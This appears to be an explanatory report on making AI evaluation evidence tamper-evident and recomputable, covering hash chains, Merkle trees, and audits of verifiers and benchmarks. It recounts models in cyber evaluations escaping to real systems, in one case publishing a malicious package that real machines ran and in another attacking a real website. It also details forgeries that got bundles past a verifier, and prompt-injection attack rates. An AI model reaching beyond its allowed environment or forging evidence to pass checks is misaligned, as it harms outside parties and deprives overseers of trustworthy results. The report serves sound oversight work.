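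OpenAI has been less clear about biology. A year after ChatGPT agent, its cards still described models as "treated as" High. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined in November 2026 that two new models "meet" the High threshold for biology, although results on the tests for that level had slipped slightly. OpenAI may have good evidence for the new wording, but slightly lower scores do not explain it. A provisional status would be more useful if the company named the test that would settle it and a date for the next review.

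A company can also end the uncertainty by changing the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. A more precise definition may well be an improvement, but changing it when the models are close to the old threshold weakens the threshold as a precaution at least as much.

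OpenAI has since asked for more evidence before a model can move forward. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage from research to public release, and new "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If reviewers apply these requirements strictly, a crashed evaluation will delay a model, because the missing result will leave a gap in the argument for releasing it.

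## Hash-chained evidence logs and results that others can recompute

The argument for releasing a model rests on stored evaluation results, which a reviewer may read months after the test. By then, a mistake, a clean-up script or deliberate editing may have changed a file. The reviewer needs to be able to detect such a change and, if possible, recompute the result from the raw data.

### A chain of four records

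A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which is always the same for the same file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose an evaluation has four checks. The harness writes a record of each one and calculates a fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new record:

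```
F1 = H(start value + "check 1: pass")
F2 = H(F1 + "check 2: violation")
F3 = H(F2 + "check 3: pass")
F4 = H(F3 + "check 4: unable to determine")
```

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. The four records and their fingerprints form a *hash chain*. Now someone changes record 2 from "violation" to "pass" and leaves the stored fingerprints alone. An auditor who recalculates the chain from the start finds this:

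| Record | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1: pass | F1 | F1 | yes |
| Check 2: pass (was "violation") | F2 | G2 | no |
| Check 3: pass | F3 | G3 | no |
| Check 4: unable to determine | F4 | G4 | no |

Records 3 and 4 are unchanged, but their fingerprints no longer match because each depends on the one before. A more careful forger could store G2 in place of F2, which would move the first mismatch to record 3. Replacing F3 and F4 too would make the chain consistent again, but it would end in G4, so anyone who had noted F4 beforehand could tell that the log had changed.

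The records need a fixed format because the hash depends on every character. Two programs might write the same score as 0.5 and 0.50, or list the same fields in a different order, and the hashes would differ even though the data had not changed. Alpay and Başaran (2026) prevent this in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* by sorting the field names, dropping optional spaces and writing each number as the shortest decimal that converts back to the same stored value. Without such rules, harmless differences would cause false alarms, and an auditor might learn to ignore the alarms.

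### What a valid chain can hide

A chain can pass every test an auditor runs on it and still mislead, in at least four ways:

| What happened | Does the chain still verify? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone cut off the last records | yes | Publish the final fingerprint |
| Someone rewrote the whole log and recalculated it | yes | Give fingerprints to an outside witness or timestamping service |
| Nobody logged a run | yes | Fix the list of expected checks in advance |
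| The harness logged a false value | yes | Recompute the value from the raw outputs |

If someone deletes records 3 and 4 from the example, the first two still form a valid chain. Even a single edit to the end of a log can go undetected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents and reports tests that tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone detected every swap of neighbouring entries, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. In both cases it missed the change to the last entry, because no later entry could reveal it.

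Publishing F4 lets others detect both a cut and a complete rewrite, provided the log's owner cannot also replace the published copy. A fingerprint on the evaluator's own website is therefore weak protection against the evaluator. A timestamping service is better because it signs the fingerprint together with the date. The signature shows that the log existed in this form on that date, but not that its contents were true.

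An owner can also keep two versions of a log, each a valid chain, and show them to different readers. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that no internal check detected such a fork, and they caught it only by comparing each version with fingerprints deposited outside the system.

Unlogged runs are harder to detect because they leave nothing to compare. A team could run an evaluation five times and log only the best result, and the chain would still pass verification. *XScientist*, a record-keeping system for AI agents that do research, keeps failed experiments in the history and adds each correction as a new record that points to the old one. But Luo (2026) acknowledges that the system cannot recover events that nobody recorded. The remedy, as with Jeon's release gate, is an independent count of what should be there. For a log, this means that the team writes down the planned runs and deposits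 the plan's fingerprint before the first run starts.

False values are the most serious gap for automated evaluation because they can enter the log without anyone being dishonest. A hash chain would have preserved the passes that Xu's pipeline recorded for skipped probes. A forger can also log invented numbers and hash them correctly.

### Timestamps, intruders and Merkle trees

Linked fingerprints are older than most of the software that uses them. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, published by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta in 1991, addressed the problem that anyone can change the date on a computer file. It proposed a timestamping service that includes in each certificate a link to the one before, so that even the service could not insert a backdated document later. A company they founded later printed a weekly fingerprint in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, so that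 it could not rewrite its log unnoticed without also replacing the copies of the newspaper in every library.

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a way to protect logs on a computer that an intruder might later take over. It secures each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key and destroys the old one, so the intruder cannot forge entries from before the break-in. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, no such design can guarantee the entries that the machine writes after the intruder has full control.

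A chain is also awkward for anyone who wants to prove a single entry. To connect record 2 with the final fingerprint, an auditor needs every record after it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing in pairs. For four records with fingerprints h1 to h4, it works like this:

```
left  = H(h1 + h2)
right = H(h3 + h4)
root  = H(left + right)
```

The owner publishes only the root. To prove that record 2 belongs to the log, the owner gives the auditor record 2, h1 and `right`, and the auditor recalculates the root from them. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. A million records need about 20 fingerprints, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 fingerprints take 640 bytes.

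This lets an evaluator whose test items are confidential show a regulator one disputed transcript and prove that it was in the original log without revealing the rest.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The organizations that issue certificates submit them to these logs, where anyone can look for certificates that should not have been issued. A similar public log for evaluations would make it harder for a developer to show different results to different regulators.

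### What tamper evidence costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their system by adding one layer at a time to an ordinary log:

| Configuration | Median time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| Structured records and hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| The same, with a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
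| The same, with signed deposits to an outside register | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

They report that the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, but these are totals. The increase over the plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, or roughly 0.3 seconds and 2.4 megabytes for an agent that takes 10,000 actions.

The median doesn't reflect a slower step that follows every 100 events, when the system closes a batch and signs its fingerprint. This takes up to about 30 milliseconds, which could add another three seconds over 10,000 actions if the agent had to wait, although a production system could do it in the background. Even with the wait, the delay is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

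The outside register in this design is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, depositing a fingerprint for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Larger batches cost less but leave a larger number of recent events unprotected. With one event per second and batches of 100, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of events.

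Most evaluators probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider storage that can't be overwritten enough for internal audits, and suggest that a timestamping service or shared public log may be cheaper where both sides trust it. They argue for a blockchain when a dispute arises between organizations that never agreed on a neutral party. They did not measure the alternatives, and nearly all their tests used artificial workloads. On 38 actions from five real coding-agent runs, the added time was about 14 microseconds per event.

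None of these layers covers an action that bypasses the recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues list first among the system's limitations.

### A trading benchmark with sealed rounds

*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage share portfolios, shows how a hash chain works in a full evaluation and where it no longer helps. In each round, an agent gathers market data, analyses it, chooses how to divide the money, trades and reviews the outcome. Qu and Chen ran five models through 26 simulated rounds covering a year, then six newer models through 18 trading days on a broker's practice account.

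At the end of each round, the system stores a hash of the inputs the agent saw and another of the decision it made. It also uses the round's hash to compute the next round's hash. To verify a run, a program recomputes every hash from the stored record, compares it with the stored value and checks that each round is correctly linked to the next. If an edit has made the record inconsistent, the program detects it at the first altered round.

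Qu and Chen acknowledge that the chain tests only the consistency of whatever database the auditor receives. With no outside anchor, somebody could replace the whole database and recalculate the chain. Their appendix claims that anyone holding the database can confirm that the recorded decisions are the ones the system produced, but by their own account the chain cannot establish that. They could easily close much of this gap by printing the final fingerprints in the paper.

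Every run in the main results passed verification, including one whose high score was worthless because it had completed only 5 of the 26 rounds. That run, by one configuration of the model qwen3-235b, had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, which measures an investment's returns relative to how much they fluctuate. The score was about three times the next best and beat all eight simple strategies used for comparison. In seven attempts, the configuration never got beyond ten rounds, because it kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of room.

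Qu and Chen call the score an artifact of a self-selected window and report it beside the round count. The valid chain confirmed that nobody had altered the five rounds, but a reader also needed the planned number, 26, to know that 21 were missing.

In the live test, the software recorded a failure as a decision 17 times. Two models sometimes failed to deliver a usable portfolio, one because it used up its permitted tool calls and the other because it left a required list empty. The software then kept the existing portfolio and recorded "hold", which looked like a judgment because human managers often have good reasons to hold. This happened with Gemini-3.5-flash on 9 of 18 days and with minimax-m3 on 8, always when they worked without a committee of other agents.

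All 12 live logs passed verification because the hashes matched what the software had written. Qu and Chen found the cause of the holds in the contents of the records, which included a marker for cut-off output and a count of failed attempts. They then changed the software to repair simple format errors and to retry failed decisions openly. Neither model held on any of the six remaining days. Qu and Chen made several changes at once and had no comparison group, but the timing suggests that the holds were faults.

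A run can also have a valid chain when a simulation setting is wrong. In one such run, the highest of the benchmark's several trading-cost levels charged about 5.3% of the portfolio per round, which reduced its value by 75% over the year. Qu and Chen judged this implausible and the setting miscalibrated.

The system had recorded a round on 19 June, when the American stock exchange was closed for a holiday. Deleting it would have broken the hash chains, so the round stayed in all 12 logs and was excluded from the scores in a published list. Readers can see both the entry and the reason for ignoring it.

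### Recomputing the number itself

To check a published figure, a reader needs an unaltered log, a list of the records that went into the figure, and the method for combining them.

Alpay and Başaran build this connection into a record of speed and accuracy tests on graphics processors. The record has four layers:

1. *Observations* hold single measurements, with the settings, the state of the device and a fingerprint of the output.
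2. *Reductions* name a simple calculation, such as a median, the fingerprints of its inputs and the result.
3. *Claims* are the numbers as they appear in the paper, each with the fingerprint of its source.
4. The *root* lists the fingerprints of all the claims.

The audit recalculates all the fingerprints, confirms that every record they point to is present, and repeats each calculation to check the stored result. It needs only the archive, not the original hardware. If a median in the paper did not follow from the stored measurements, the audit would fail. Alpay and Başaran also print the beginning of the root fingerprint in the paper, so a reader can tell whether a later copy of the archive matches the original.

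The stored measurements could still be wrong. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large data centres in which roughly one processor core in a thousand gave incorrect results without reporting an error. They therefore add a direct test of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in running a language model.

Suppose a device reports C as the product of matrices A and B. An auditor can check this without repeating the multiplication by picking a random column of numbers, *x*, and comparing A(B*x*) with C*x*, which must be equal if C is correct. A wrong C passes one such test at most half the time, so it passes eight at most once in 256. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, eight tests take about 1/170 as many multiplications as repeating the work.

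Computers round numbers, so even a correct product leaves a small difference. Alpay and Başaran measured the largest difference that correct products gave on the same device and set the tolerance at three times that value. When they flipped a single bit in a correct product, the difference rose to more than three times the tolerance, and the test rejected the altered product.

Repeating a run is a weaker test. In another experiment, the injected fault was identical every time, so repeated runs agreed perfectly, while an algebraic check caught the error. Similarly, three evaluation runs can agree because a broken grader fails in the same way each time.

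The random columns must also be unpredictable. A producer who knows them in advance can arrange the errors so that the test does not detect them, and Alpay and Başaran hid an error half as large as the product this way. They prevent this by deriving the columns from a hash of the claimed result, so the producer has to commit to an answer before learning how the auditor will test it.

Few AI evaluations have a shortcut like this, but many can at least rerun the grader. If the harness saves the model's raw answers, anyone can repeat a text comparison and get the same verdict. Rodrigues and colleagues similarly regraded their mechanical parts from saved code. A language model used as a judge may give a different verdict the second time, so CLQT stores the judge's scores and reuses them to recalculate the results. This reproduces the published numbers but does not test the judge.

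Outsiders are sometimes not allowed to see the model or the scoring rules. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses a language model to help assess research proposals. If the agency revealed its scoring rules, applicants could tailor their proposals to the model. Bicakci proposes running the evaluation in a protected area of the processor, which signs a statement of the software it started. A dated record links the output to hashes of the submission, the model and the scoring rules.

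An auditor could use this to confirm that the agency applied the declared model and rules to the submitted text. Bicakci states that this would not make the assessment fair or correct. This check also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and a processor can attest that a grader ran even if the grader is faulty.

### How many published results can be replayed

Inspect Evals is the public collection of tests for UK AISI's Inspect framework. Anyone can download a test and run it on a current model, but that does not show whether an earlier published result was right. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to use public evidence to reconstruct past results for 124 evaluations in one frozen version of the collection. They succeeded for 14, or about 11%.

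Each evaluation had to pass eight gates in order, and Qin and Tong recorded the first one it failed. They give a full breakdown for 103 of the 110 evaluations that stopped. The other seven were in a separate random sample of ten.

| Gate | Question | Stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can the sources and results be tied to exact versions? | 47 |
| 2 | Is there one definite claim to replay? | 1 |
| 3 | Is it clear what the score measures? | 8 |
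| 4 | Are the original outputs and verdicts available? | 47 |
| 5 | Can the scoring method run? | 0 |
| 6 | Have reviewers settled which scoring rules count? | 0 |
| 7 | Does the calculation finish? | 0 |
| 8 | Do the combined results verify? | 0 |

At the fourth gate, 35 evaluations lacked outputs from several models on the same test items. Nine lacked a complete record of a judge model's decisions, and one lacked the final state of the environment an agent had worked in. In two cases nobody had declared how to count missing outcomes.

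The table shows only the first obstacle each evaluation met. An evaluation that stopped at gate 1 never reached gate 5, so the zeros at the later gates don't mean that scoring is free of problems. For each record, Qin and Tong also kept a list of further problems and the minimum material needed for a replay.

They kept each of the 110 stops in the total as "unable to determine", with its reason, because leaving them out would have made the remaining 14 look like the whole collection. They did not score the stops as zeros, because a zero would be a judgment on the benchmark or the model, and they had found only that the evidence was missing. They also did not fill the gaps with new runs. A new run uses a current model, judge or test environment, so it may be useful but cannot show what happened in the old one.

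Qin and Tong also tested whether their procedure failed closed. They took five evaluations with complete evidence and made four incomplete versions of each, removing either the sources, the claim, the definition of the score or the observations. The procedure stopped all 20 incomplete versions at the right gate and let the five complete ones through.

The census covers one version of one collection, so it gives no estimate for AI evaluation in general. Qin and Tong searched the public repository, the papers and the pages linked from them, and do not rule out evidence elsewhere. Some developers may hold complete private logs, but these don't help an outsider check the published claim.

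Even complete evidence may not settle a result if the scoring rule is open to interpretation. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, and Qin and Tong audited it separately from the census. Under the published counting rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented but disputed rule, the rates were 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both rules. For others to recompute a result, the log must therefore include both the samples and the rule for which ones count.

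### Searching 141,000 old runs

Evaluators sometimes need old records to answer questions nobody had thought of when the tests ran. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations to see whether any model had reached real computers instead of simulated ones. According to an opinion column in SC Media, it found three cases. In one, a model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious package to a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

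Random sampling would probably have missed the three cases among 141,000 runs, since a check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including even one. Anthropic could find them only because records of the runs still existed. Because it was searching its own records, it depended more on their completeness than on protection against forgery, but an outside investigator would have needed both.

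The column describes a related failure in a test that the company Irregular ran for OpenAI. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did. A made-up target name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that site, treating it as part of the exercise. If the log had recorded only the intended setting, "no internet access", a hash chain would have protected a false statement from alteration.

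SC Media's columnist wants each run to leave a dated record that covers:

- the version of the harness or environment
- the network access that was actually in effect
- the list of targets
- the settings of the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- an identifier for the stored evidence

These details let an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration find every run that used it and tell the affected customers. Otherwise, someone has to reconstruct the history by hand, perhaps after the logs have expired. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario, which is a particularly strong reason to record shared components.

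The list covers faults in the environment. For others to recompute a score, the record would also have to include the raw outputs, the grader's version and verdicts, and the rule for missing results.

### When the log stops working

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system in use. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, the article does not prescribe cryptographic protection, so an editable log could satisfy it. The article also does not cover the tests that a developer runs before release.

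A logging system can fail, for example when its disk is full. Control AU-5 in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, requires an organization to choose whom the system alerts when this happens, how quickly, and what else the system does. Its examples of further actions include shutting down, overwriting the oldest records and no longer producing new ones, so the basic control permits failing open. A stricter, optional addition requires the system to shut down fully or partly, or to continue with reduced functions, unless it has another way to keep a log.

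A model evaluation can usually wait, unlike access to a hospital's patient records, so a harness that cannot write its log should pause. If it has already continued without logging, the affected checks should count as "unable to determine", because nobody can later establish what they examined.

Losing contact with the outside service that stores a log's hashes is less serious than losing the log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, agents keep working when the blockchain is unavailable, and the unprotected stretch of the log grows until the connection returns. This is acceptable during a test if the release gate waits until the missing hashes are on the blockchain. The system's verifier returns one of three results (verified, tampered or incomplete), and a gate that fails closed would accept only "verified".

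## A verifier that accepted false numbers

A gate that accepts only "verified" results depends on the program that verifies them. Hill wrote such a program and, in August 2026, published a study of how it had certified false results. Hill also measured how many of the program's safeguards could be removed without causing any test to fail.

### What a bundle declares

Hill's format, Verifiable Agent Claims, packs the evidence for an evaluation into a *bundle* that a stranger can check offline. A bundle contains:

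- the evidence files, each with its hash
- a summary of headline numbers, such as how many verdicts the evaluation produced
- a list of checks that connect the summary to values the verifier can recalculate from the files

The verifier checks each file against its hash, recalculates the numbers and compares them with the summary. If it finds no fault, it prints "structural verification: PASS" and lists what it has proved, including "declared results recomputed from artifacts". The summary of an accepted bundle goes into a public registry and onto a web page.

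Hill publicly invited others to replay his results, and an outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited the verifier. In one test bundle, D'Erme took the evidence file, which had held 3 verdicts, replaced its contents with the word `null`, which stands for an empty value, and recorded the correct hash of the new file. The bundle's summary declared 9999 verdicts.

The verifier accepted the bundle even though its file was empty. The recalculation had no data to check, so it found nothing that contradicted the false value of 9999. The hash matched because it was the correct hash of the empty file.

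D'Erme's first report contained eight bundles that wrongly passed, five of them with false numbers. He also found that the same bundle could pass on one computer and fail on another with a different text encoding. Hill adopted the fix for the false numbers and then searched the repaired verifier for the same kind of mistake.

### Four more forgeries

Hill found four more ways to get a false bundle accepted. In each one, a comparison that should have exposed the forgery did not take place:

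| What the forger does | Missing comparison |
|---|---|
| Stores the summary numbers as text, "9999" instead of 9999 | The declared number with the recalculated one, because the verifier skipped anything not stored as a number |
| Removes a check from the list | The declared number with the specific value it should match, because no rule required a check for every evidence file |
| Writes "Critical" instead of "critical" on failed tests | The severity label with the list of valid labels, because an unknown label counted as zero |
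| Deletes the stamps that identify the harness, tasks and prompt | The stamps in the evidence with those the bundle declares, because the comparison ran only if the evidence contained a stamp |

The capital letter works through ordinary arithmetic. One type of bundle reports a vulnerability score, which is the weight of the failed tests divided by the weight of all the tests. A critical test weighs 8, a high one 4 and a medium one 2. In Hill's example, one of two critical tests failed, as did the only medium one, while the high one passed:

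```
honest:  (8 + 2) / (8 + 8 + 4 + 2) = 10/22 = 0.45
forged:  (0 + 0) / (8 + 0 + 4 + 0) =  0/12 = 0
```

Capitalizing the labels on the failed tests removes those tests' weight from both the numerator and the denominator of the score. The verifier then confirms a perfect score of zero, even though the evidence still lists the failures.

When Hill changed three stamps to nonsense, the verifier rejected the bundle and listed all three, but it accepted the bundle when he deleted them. If a comparison runs only when both values are present, whoever supplies one of them can prevent the comparison by leaving that value out. The verifier should treat a missing stamp as a mismatch, as another part of Hill's program already did.

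Hill's written specification explicitly allowed two of these gaps by letting non-numeric values through and giving an unknown severity a weight of zero. Hill lists the zero weight among four audit findings that the specification "refuted", and counts this in the project's favour. But D'Erme seems to have been right about the severity rule. Although documented, this fail-open default was unsafe because it made one of the forgeries possible.

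### Deleting refusals one at a time

Four forgeries do not show how common the problem was, so Hill measured how much of the verifier's power to reject was under test. He called each line that adds a reason for rejecting a bundle a *refusal site*. A program deleted one such line, ran all the tests, restored the line and moved on to the next:

```
original:   if declared != recalculated:
                add "summary mismatch" to failures

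altered:    if declared != recalculated:
                do nothing
```

If every test still passes after the deletion, the refusal could vanish by accident and nobody would know. This is a form of *mutation testing*, in which programmers damage code on purpose to see whether the tests notice. Hill counted a deletion as caught if any of three things happened:

1. One of the verifier's 114 unit tests failed.
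2. The verifier stopped accepting a bundle known to be good.
3. The verifier stopped rejecting one of 16 bundles that Hill had deliberately tampered with.

The tests caught the deletion of 37 of the verifier's 112 refusal sites and missed the other 75, or 67%. The largest group of missed deletions (26) involved totals that the verifier recalculates from raw data.

A separate CI job ran the 16 tampered bundles to prove that the verifier could reject something. They caught none of the 75 deletions that the unit tests had missed, and could not have, because the unit tests already checked the verdict on each of the same bundles. On their own, the tampered bundles caught 10 of the 112 deletions.

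The bundles could not have caught more than 16 deletions, however well Hill had designed them. Each bundle can expose at most one deletion, and this verifier had seven times as many refusals as bundles. A bundle that triggers a single refusal gets through only if that refusal is deleted, and if it triggers more than one, deleting any one of them still leaves another to block it.

The measurement also pointed to three of the four forgeries, each of which got around a refusal whose deletion the tests had missed. It could not point to the fourth, which removes a check from the evidence file, because the verifier had no refusal for a missing check, so there was nothing to delete.

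Some of the 75 refusals may have been impossible for any bundle to trigger, in which case losing them would do no harm. Hill did not test this for each one at the time. In a later version he triggered all but a few, and over the whole project he found only five lines that were dead or unreachable, so most of the 75 were probably real gaps.

### Fixing bugs and testing refusals

Hill fixed the four faults and added a tampered bundle for each. The fixes introduced seven refusals, and the tests caught the deletion of only two. On the original 112 sites, the tests still caught 37.

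He then added a test for each of the 75 missed deletions. A typical test submits a bundle with a single fault and requires the verifier to return exactly the right list of reasons. A looser test could pass because the verifier had rejected the bundle for a different reason.

| Stage | Refusal sites | Deletions caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first audit's fix | 112 | 37 | 33.0% |
| After fixing the four forgeries | 119 | 39 | 32.8% |
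| After adding the 75 tests | 119 | 112 | 94.1% |
| Later version, without three unreachable lines | 143 | 143 | 100% |

Hill acknowledges that the comparison between the two approaches is less fair than the table suggests. Writing 75 tests takes much more effort than writing four tampered bundles. Hill also designed each test to fail if a particular refusal disappeared, so the score was almost certain to rise. Fixing the four bugs was still useful because it blocked four working forgeries.

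Better evidence for the method comes from code that Hill wrote afterwards. The share of deletions caught fell several more times as he added refusals without tests, even though the number caught never went down. He had set up CI to require a minimum share, and it blocked a version in which he had added a comparison and forgotten to test it.

A verifier could still meet a minimum share while tests covered less of it. Hill found that moving four refusals into one shared function reduced the count from 143 to 140. Deleting the shared line would disable all four refusals at once, which tests easily detect, so the share could stay high.

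Hill therefore wrote the expected number of sites into the program, which now stops if the count differs. Jeon's objection to hard-coded counts matters less here, because an outdated number only stops the run until someone confirms the new count.

### Seven reports of success with nothing measured

Hill also recorded seven occasions when his own tools reported success without measuring what they were supposed to measure:

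| What the tool seemed to show | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The verifier refused all 16 tampered bundles | The verifier had never started |
| The same result, months later | The script had the wrong path to the verifier |
| A forged bundle passed | The edit had failed on a wrong filename, so the verifier had checked the original |
| A fifth forgery worked | The test had used an outdated copy of the code |
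| The tests caught all 119 deletions | Some tests were already failing before any deletion |
| An edit had updated the paper's abstract | The replacement command had found no match and changed nothing |
| CI tested bundles from related projects | A wrong folder path had caused those tests to skip |

The false score of 119 out of 119 came from the first run after Hill fixed the four forgeries. The new rules had correctly made two old tests fail. The test suite then failed after every deletion, so the program counted them all as caught. It now starts only if all tests pass on the undamaged code, a standard precaution in mutation testing.

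In the first two cases, the script counted any nonzero exit code as a refusal. Since refusal was the desired result, a crash looked like success. The same can happen in a test for dangerous abilities. Hill's remedy is to run the verifier on a good bundle alongside the bad ones, because a verifier that cannot start won't accept the good one.

A verifier that starts can still reject a bundle for the wrong reason. Git's usual settings on Windows change the line endings in text files, which changes their hashes. On a copy with changed line endings, the verifier rejected the good bundle with 13 hash mismatches. It also rejected all 20 tampered bundles in the newer collection, but for 14 of them it no longer reported the fault that Hill had planted. A script that checked only exit codes would not have detected this difference, so a test that expects a rejection should also check the reported reason.

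### What a score of 100% still allows

A perfect score means that the tests detect the removal of any counted refusal, but it cannot reveal a needed refusal that nobody has written. On 18 August, D'Erme reported another silent pass in the version that scored 143 out of 143. He had replaced an evidence file with a symbolic link, a pointer to a file outside the bundle.

The verifier followed the link, found matching contents, passed the bundle and reported it as self-contained. When Hill removed the outside file, the bundle failed. The verdict therefore depended on what else was on the reader's computer, which defeats the purpose of a bundle that anyone can check.

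Hill put off fixing the fault until after publication because the fix would add refusals and change the numbers in the paper. That keeps the study reproducible, but an immediate fix would have been better for anyone relying on the verifier in the meantime.

D'Erme also found that the verifier accepts the declared accuracy of real models without comparing it with their recorded failures. Even the bundle that Hill uses as his good example contains accuracies of 0.66 and 0.9 for one series whose failure records imply lower values.

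After the forgery that removed a check, Hill added a rule that each evidence file must be referred to by at least one check. But a check can open a file and ignore most of it. Hill corrupted the contents of 11 referenced files, updated the hashes, and found that four of the altered bundles still passed. Most of the affected values were minor, such as a format version, but one was a count of models that no check recalculated.

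Hill wrote the verifier, the tests, the deletion program and the paper, and all 11 entries in the registry come from his own projects. D'Erme's audit is the only outside evidence. The deletion program also skipped six places where the verifier uses a different kind of code to reject a bundle. The 67% therefore applies to one program on one date and is not an estimate for other verifiers. The mechanism is easier to trust because the code is public and anyone can run a bundle for each of the four forgeries.

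### Audits that changed nothing

Researchers also audit benchmarks to see whether they measure what their names promise. One common method edits the test items. Changing the layout or wording should leave the score about the same, while reversing the meaning should normally change it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, applied this method to safety benchmarks and recorded how their own audit went wrong. They summarized each result as a ratio:

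```
ratio = change after reversing the meaning
        / larger of the changes after layout and wording edits
```

A high ratio is supposed to show that the score responds more to meaning than to presentation. But if an edit never reaches the model, the score doesn't change, which looks like stability and can raise the ratio.

One type of edit changed the labels on the answer options, but the program stored the new label style in a field that the scoring code did not read. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, 100% of these edits left the scored prompt unchanged. The share was only 0.2% and 1.8% in a check that used an older prompt builder from a different file. The researchers had repaired the older code but not the code that produced the scores.

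Li and colleagues found four other kinds of fault:

- *Unreadable answers.* On TruthfulQA, the program could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. An edit that changed the style of the replies could therefore change the score.
- *Wrong scoring.* A score of 99% on CrowS-Pairs, which pairs more and less stereotyped sentences, looked like near-perfect fairness. In fact the program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
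- *Broken pairing.* The calculation of error margins resampled the original and edited items separately, although each edited item belongs with its original.
- *A measure that does not fit.* BBQ tests for social bias, so a fair model should give the same answer when an item names a different group. The ratio penalizes that stability.

The repairs introduced another scoring fault. New code for ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, looked up the probabilities of two answers but received probabilities for only the 50 most likely words. On most items neither answer was among them, so the code defaulted to the more common class. Layout and wording edits then appeared to change nothing, while reversing the meaning produced a change of 0.2. The formula divides the second change by the first and replaces a denominator of zero with 0.01, so the ratio would have been 20. The researchers noticed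 the fault only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

The study covered two open models with about seven billion parameters each and five benchmarks, with 200 items per benchmark. That gave ten combinations of model and benchmark, which Li and colleagues call cells. They put each cell through a gate with six conditions:

| Result | Cells | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The edits missed the scorer, or the ratio did not fit the benchmark | Both models on CrowS-Pairs, Mistral on BBQ | 3 |
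| Nobody had validated the scorer | Both models on ToxiGen, Qwen on XSTest | 3 |
| Failed a numerical condition | Qwen on BBQ, Mistral on XSTest | 2 |
| Passed the working conditions, but only exploratory | Both models on TruthfulQA | 2 |
| Confirmed | None | 0 |

No cell could have been confirmed, because two of the six conditions were still only proposals. The gate counted the missing conditions as failures, and Li and colleagues stress that the zero confirmations are not a finding about the benchmarks. Seven of the ten cells changed verdict after the pipeline was repaired, which is more informative about the audit itself.

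The highest ratio, about 85, was for Mistral on XSTest, a cell that failed the gate. XSTest tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Layout and wording edits moved the score by at most 0.012, and dividing by such a small number made the ratio large.

The two exploratory cells also warrant caution. On TruthfulQA, reversing the meaning changed the score by 1.000 for both models, so practically every answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Models that understood the edits might produce this result, but so might models that ignored them and repeated their old answers, because the answer key had reversed. Li and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, though they acknowledge that the ratio cannot rule out an undetected scoring fault.

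The paper recommends that auditors publish a record of every fault, including what the wrong number looked like, how far the correction moved it and whether a repair had caused the fault. Its evidence is a single case study, from which a third model and a planned human check were dropped. The code and data had not yet been released.

### Older cases in hardware and software signing

Chip designers encountered silent passes decades earlier in *model checking*, which uses a program to prove that a design has a certain property in every possible situation. For example, the property might be that the chip eventually acknowledges every request. If the simulated environment never sends a request, the property holds and the proof succeeds without showing whether the chip would acknowledge one.

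Ilan Beer and colleagues reported in a 2001 paper, which Hill quotes, that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid during the first runs of hardware verification at IBM. Every such case pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the simulated environment.

*Vacuity detection* finds these cases by replacing part of a property and checking again. If the property still holds when "acknowledges" is replaced with something impossible, the proof did not depend on the acknowledgements. Like Hill's deletions, this method changes something that ought to matter and checks whether the result changes. IBM's 20% and Hill's 67% are not comparable, however, because IBM counted properties that held trivially and Hill counted refusals that could disappear unnoticed.

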